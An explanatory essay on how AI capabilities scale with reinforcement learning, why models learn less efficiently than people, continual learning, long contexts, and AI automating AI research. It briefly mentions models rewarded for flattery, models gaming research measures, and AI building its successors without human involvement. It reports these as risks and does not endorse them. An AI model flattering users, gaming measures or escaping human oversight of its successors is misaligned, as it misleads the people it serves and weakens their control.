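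Some later work supports his view. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a project that trained a small model on a mix of reasoning tasks for 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can also extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. This makes sense because practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones from almost zero to a level where the model starts earning rewards. The Tsinghua result is therefore better read as a limit of particular training recipes than of RL itself.

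A 2026 result in mathematics shows how far models can go in a field where a program can check the work. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which human mathematicians had proved in three dimensions only the year before. A day after the models found the proof, it had been translated into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

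This proof makes it hard to argue that such models can only reproduce known solutions. RL's contribution is less clear, because OpenAI's pre-training had also improved a great deal. Settling the Tsinghua question for these models would require giving their base versions thousands of attempts at the same problems.

### How gains grow with compute

In February 2026, Patel remarked to Amodei that there was no publicly known scaling law for RL. Amodei replied that RL scales in the same way as pre-training. Other companies had published results showing that math contest scores were "log-linear" in training time, meaning each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. Amodei said Anthropic saw the same pattern on "a wide variety of RL tasks".

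Khatri and colleagues had proposed one four months earlier, after experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that an S-shaped curve fitted better than the kind of power law used for pre-training:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

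In their best recipe, $B$ was about 2, so a model has made 10% of its possible gain at a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$. Between those points the curve is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a company training in that range would see what Amodei described. Past that range, another tenfold increase would add only the last tenth of the gain.

The curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, closely matched the results up to 100,000. But it holds for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and developers can raise the ceiling by changing either the model or the method. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one test, and allowing longer answers also helped. A larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Amodei's claim can therefore hold for a company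 that keeps improving its models and adding tasks, even though performance flattens out within each run.

These curves don't measure transfer any better than the pre-training laws do. Khatri and colleagues tested their models on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. When they trained on small batches, scores on the held-out problems kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled.

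In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 that raising a contest score from 20% to 80% requires either about 10,000 times as much RL compute or letting the model think for 100 times as long. Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first because RL started so small. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase adds only about 9% to the total. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, as Ord thought it already did for xAI's Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

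Ord concluded that RL would need about a million times more compute to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. This figure is very rough because he multiplied several estimates, relied heavily on one mathematics contest, and assumed that RL methods wouldn't get more efficient. His point about the end of cheap growth is sounder, since it needs only simple arithmetic.

Ord expected this to slow AI progress, but so far it hasn't. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an investigation at Anthropic in which METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the preceding period. METR saw no strong diminishing returns. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR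 found most informative. METR also thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup, so progress may have been faster than Ord forecast without RL compute becoming any cheaper.

### The forecasts of May 2025

Douglas made several predictions that are now due or nearly due. The table gives their state in early December 2026.

| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
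| Close to a junior engineer's day of work | End of 2025 to May 2026 | Met on METR's tasks at 50% success, but not at 80% |
| Three edits in a row in Photoshop | May 2026 | Not settled by these tests |
| Flight booking "totally solved" | May 2026 | Doubtful, as some websites block agents |
| Taxes, including a search through the inbox | End of 2026, if a company cares enough to train for it | Partial evidence |

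The software prediction was the most accurate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026 at a 50% success rate, which is more than a working day, but only about one hour at 80%. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as when Kaplan discussed them in 2025.

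The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, and even 12 hours is longer than a working day.

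A bigger doubt is whether benchmark tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The forecasts for the length of task AI can complete with 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This suggests that a day of ordinary engineering is harder for a model than a well-defined task of the same length. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the forecasts were extrapolations.

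METR's tasks are largely about software, so results on them are weak evidence of how well models can use Photoshop or book flights. Douglas had argued that using a computer was not fundamentally different from programming, only slightly harder to turn into a feedback loop. Websites can also block agents that are capable of a task. Kourabi and Patel report that Amazon blocked OpenAI's shopping agent, and a travel site could do the same to an agent that books flights.

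Douglas's prediction about taxes is hard to disprove because of its condition. If models failed, he could always blame nobody having cared enough. But some people evidently did care, since Kourabi and Patel mention accounting environments built to teach models to do taxes, and OpenAI's GDPval test of professional work includes a tax return for a fictitious person. Experts rated GPT-5.2's work on GDPval as good as or better than a human expert's about 71% of the time. However, GDPval supplies the documents, whereas Patel wanted a model to search his inbox for hotel bookings and ask whether the champagne was a business expense.

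Models have succeeded much less consistently where no program can check the answer. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models' judgment may still be improving. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, said that the company's Mythos models had better research taste than any earlier models, but not as good as an average researcher's, "maybe at Anthropic".

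## Must models learn as efficiently as people, or on the job?

Amodei and Douglas both accept that models need far more data than people do. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that this was "a genuine puzzle", but guessed that it probably didn't matter. Douglas had told Patel in May 2025 that there was no evidence models could learn as fast as people. He still thought developers could teach a model anything for which they had a clean enough reward.

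Language models learn from far more words than children do. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, according to the organizers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. At that rate, a 12-year-old has heard at most about 84 million. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or around 27 trillion words, which is over 300,000 times as much. This ratio exaggerates the gap, because Qwen3 covers 119 languages and more law and chemistry than any 12-year-old knows. But even if only a thousandth of the text went into skills the child also has, the model would have needed about 300 times as many words as the child.

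### Evolution and lifetime learning

Amodei answers that people don't start from nothing. A language model begins with random weights, whereas a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. He therefore places pre-training and RL between human evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. On this view, comparing a model's training data with one childhood leaves out what evolution contributed. He also thinks the puzzle may not matter, which is easier to understand given that a company pays for pre-training once and can then run millions of copies, while every person takes two decades to grow up.

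The analogy between pre-training and evolution is limited by how little a genome can hold. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes. A model with 2 trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 4 terabytes, over 5,000 times as much. So people can't inherit a store of knowledge like the one in a model's weights. A genome can hold a wiring plan and some rules for learning, which are close to the "core of human learning" that models lack in Patel's paraphrase of Sutton. Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, argues that about 90% of the brain learns from scratch, though neuroscientists have not settled this. If he is right, evolution explains why people learn well, but that doesn't make pre-training a substitute for evolution.

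### Are models just too small?

Bricken suggested a simpler explanation, which is that larger models learn from fewer examples and models may still be much smaller than brains. He compared a Llama model of about 2 trillion parameters with the human brain's estimated 30 to 300 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), which is 15 to 150 times as many.

His best evidence was Anthropic's work on circuits, the chains of internal features that produce an answer. In a March 2025 study, Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and for opposites became active each time, and other features then selected the language of the answer. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. Bricken added that in earlier work his team had found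 a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge using only text, and a picture of the bridge activated it too.

Shared concepts are a plausible reason why larger models need less data. But the researchers counted shared features, and did not measure how many examples either model needed to learn something new. For that, the scaling laws are more useful. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 is

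$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Take a model with 2 trillion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. A model 150 times larger would reach the same loss with about 13 trillion tokens, and an infinitely large one would still need about 11 trillion. Brain-sized models would therefore cut the data requirement by a factor of about three, when the gap with people is in the hundreds at least. This stretches the formula far beyond the models DeepMind tested, but it would have to be badly wrong for size alone to explain the gap.

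Bricken said he didn't know how to map parameters onto synapses. A parameter stays fixed while people use the model, whereas a synapse changes strength as its owner learns. Many current models also use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A synapse might be equivalent to one parameter or a hundred, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how much larger models need to become.

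### Why models don't learn on the job

Patel thinks the more serious problem comes after training. In June 2025, he argued that large companies make little use of AI because it is hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of models, not because their managers are too conservative (Patel, 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools for producing his podcast. He later told Amodei that a model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but that he had no way to help it improve as he would an employee.

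Patel's test case is a video editor. Over six months, a human editor learns what Patel likes, what his audience likes and which trade-offs to make. In June 2025, Patel's median estimate for when AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a human does was 2032.

A developer could in principle keep training a model on what happens at work. But Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that new training changes the same weights that hold older knowledge and can overwrite it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To limit this, developers can mix old data in with the new, or freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. The second method, called low-rank adaptation, works for small updates but not for large new skills.

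The lessons are also hard to extract. Douglas said that he sometimes rejects Claude's code when it is 90% right, because it is quicker to copy the useful part and fix it himself. A system that treated each rejection as a failure would learn the wrong thing. A thumbs-up can be just as misleading, since people give it to flattery. Douglas thought learning on the job would start to appear within a year or two, and that the difficulties were more social than technical. Patel disagreed, saying that nobody had stopped him from using models, but they couldn't do the work.

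Researchers disagree about how hard forgetting is to fix. Google's Nested Learning gives a model some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly, so that new information does less damage to old. Google tested it on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that it probably just makes a model forget a little less. Sutton is much more confident, and in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind his group's algorithm, although he thinks language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence.

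### Can a long context replace learning?

Amodei thinks developers may not need continual learning. He told Patel that broad training plus in-context learning "may just be enough" for a country of geniuses, though he wasn't sure and said there might be gaps. He compared in-context learning to learning on the job, but a little weaker and more short-term. He said a million tokens can hold days or weeks of human reading.

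At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Six months of full-time reading would come to about 20 million tokens, and an editor's video would add far more. So passing the video-editor test probably requires a context of at least 20 million tokens, or a good way of choosing what to keep.

Amodei called this an engineering problem, not a research problem. For every token in its context, a model stores intermediate results, called the key-value cache, in graphics processor memory. DeepSeek's engineers reported in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stores about 516 kilobytes per token, while their own DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70. At 20 million tokens, a single user would need roughly 10 terabytes with Llama or 1.4 terabytes with DeepSeek-V3. Both are more than one graphics processor can hold, but the sevenfold difference between two existing designs supports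 Amodei's view that engineers can reduce the memory needed.

Long contexts pose difficulties besides memory. Patel said that people notice a decline in quality when contexts get very long, and that context lengths had hardly grown in about two years. Ali Modarressi and colleagues measured such a decline in 2025. They hid one fact in a long text and asked a question that shared almost no words with it, so that the model couldn't just search for matching terms. All 13 models tested accept at least 128,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half as well as they did on short texts, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

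Amodei says quality drops when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. That could explain these results, and the models are now old. But training on longer contexts costs more, and finding one fact is easier than absorbing an editor's taste from six months of conversations. The longer the context, the more a model has to sort through to find the parts that matter.

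In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel also doubts that written notes can pass on a skill. Patel's example is a series of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one tries it for a session and leaves notes for the next, but however long the series gets, no student will play well on the first attempt. This is a good argument against the text files that current agents pass from one session to the next. It is weaker against a very long context, which would be like having the same student return with everything from earlier attempts.

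In the same month as his conversation with Patel, Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat that he doubted continual learning was "necessarily needed". This time he was talking about safety. Today's agents all run on one fixed set of weights, so their alignment stays constant, and he wondered whether leaving out continual learning might be a way to keep AI safe. But he had told Patel that Anthropic was working on it and had a good chance of solving it within one or two years.

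### Douglas's prediction for 2026

Douglas gave an earlier date for continual learning. On the podcast No Priors in December 2025, he said it would "probably" be solved in a satisfying way the following year. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces his forecast to that podcast but, like other later accounts, omits the "probably."

With less than a month left, the prediction looks likely to fail if "solved" means that a model's weights improve through its work. In August, Patel still treated this as a future development. On 24 November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a follow-up to an essay on automated AI research, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 could solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but "can't be my video editor".

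Douglas's prediction looks better on a looser reading. The policy writer Dean Ball reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 looked through his old projects before starting a new one and avoided a data problem he had run into two months earlier. Mowshowitz expected that month that context and saved instructions would be good enough. The prediction can't be scored precisely, because Douglas never said what he would find satisfying. In May 2025 he had asked whether text-based memory would suffice or whether models would need to update their weights. Patel's experience suggests that text was not yet enough for his editor's job.

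Amodei's deadline for the video editor has not passed. He predicted it would take roughly one to three years from February 2026, the same window he gave for the country of geniuses. His imagined editor would use a computer to study Patel's old interviews and past edits, read viewers' comments online, and ask the staff questions.

### What coding shows

Amodei's main evidence that models can manage without learning on the job comes from programming. A new engineer might take six months to understand a codebase, he said, whereas a model reads it into its context. Few users of Claude Code complained that the model hadn't worked at their company for a year. Patel replied that a codebase is an unusually complete written record, and that most jobs have nothing like it.

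He also brought up a 2025 trial by METR in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers had expected it to save them time and still believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. METR listed the developers' familiarity with the code and unwritten knowledge that the tools lacked among the likely causes, which is what Patel's argument would predict.

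Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, and that a company under so much commercial pressure would notice if its tools were slowing it down. His answer alone is weak evidence, because the developers in the trial felt faster too. But the trial used tools from early 2025. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and left them out of the study.

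Anthropic's own figures have grown quickly since. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, and a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Claude Mythos Preview had about quadrupled their output, which the company also thinks is somewhat too high. In September, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

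Staff surveys and lines of code can mislead, so METR's investigation of how fast Anthropic's models are improving is a more useful check. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. If the pace has doubled, AI now adds about 80% to the old pace, compared with the 15–20% Amodei estimated in February. The doubling is uncertain because the estimated speedup falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

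This supports Amodei's narrower claim that a model can greatly change a job without learning on it, at least where the relevant knowledge is written down and tests can check the work. It is weak evidence about the video editor. Even at Anthropic, people still make most of the choices about which goals to pursue, and the company reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about them.

### AI that finds better ways to learn

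If models can do AI research, they might find the missing learning method themselves. Kaplan told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that people would have to decide between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI systems train their own successors, which he called "the ultimate risk". Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote in May 2026 that AI would more likely than not be able to build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. On this route, today's models only have to be good enough at research to produce models that learn as people do, even if they can't learn that way themselves.

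Anthropic tried a small version of this in April 2026. It gave a team of Claude agents an open problem, how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, where a new learning algorithm would also have to work.

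Patel dismissed this route in December 2025 but reversed his position on 13 November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away.

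Patel changed his mind mainly because of progress in mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord objected that models prove results without asking deep new questions. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that measurably work and don't need new theory. He thinks much of that research involves persisting and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and that models already do both well.

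He also argues that narrow research skill can produce general ability. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for all kinds of text and images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple code. An AI that is only good at machine-learning research could likewise find an algorithm that makes its successors good at everything else. Patel expects such systems to make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

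Cindy Wu, one of Patel's readers, objected that most of the work is finding measures that capture what researchers want and that models can't game. Patel proposed several, including loss on unseen text and how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. The video game test is a good measure of sample efficiency and could run in hours. Learning a job over six months is harder to test quickly, because feedback comes only as fast as the work gets done. Automated researchers may therefore make faster progress on getting models to learn from few examples than on getting them to learn a job like editing Patel's videos.

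Patel has changed his forecast but still considers current models worse than people at almost everything. Others who accept that AI could speed up its own development expect it to take longer. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published two weeks after his essay, the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.
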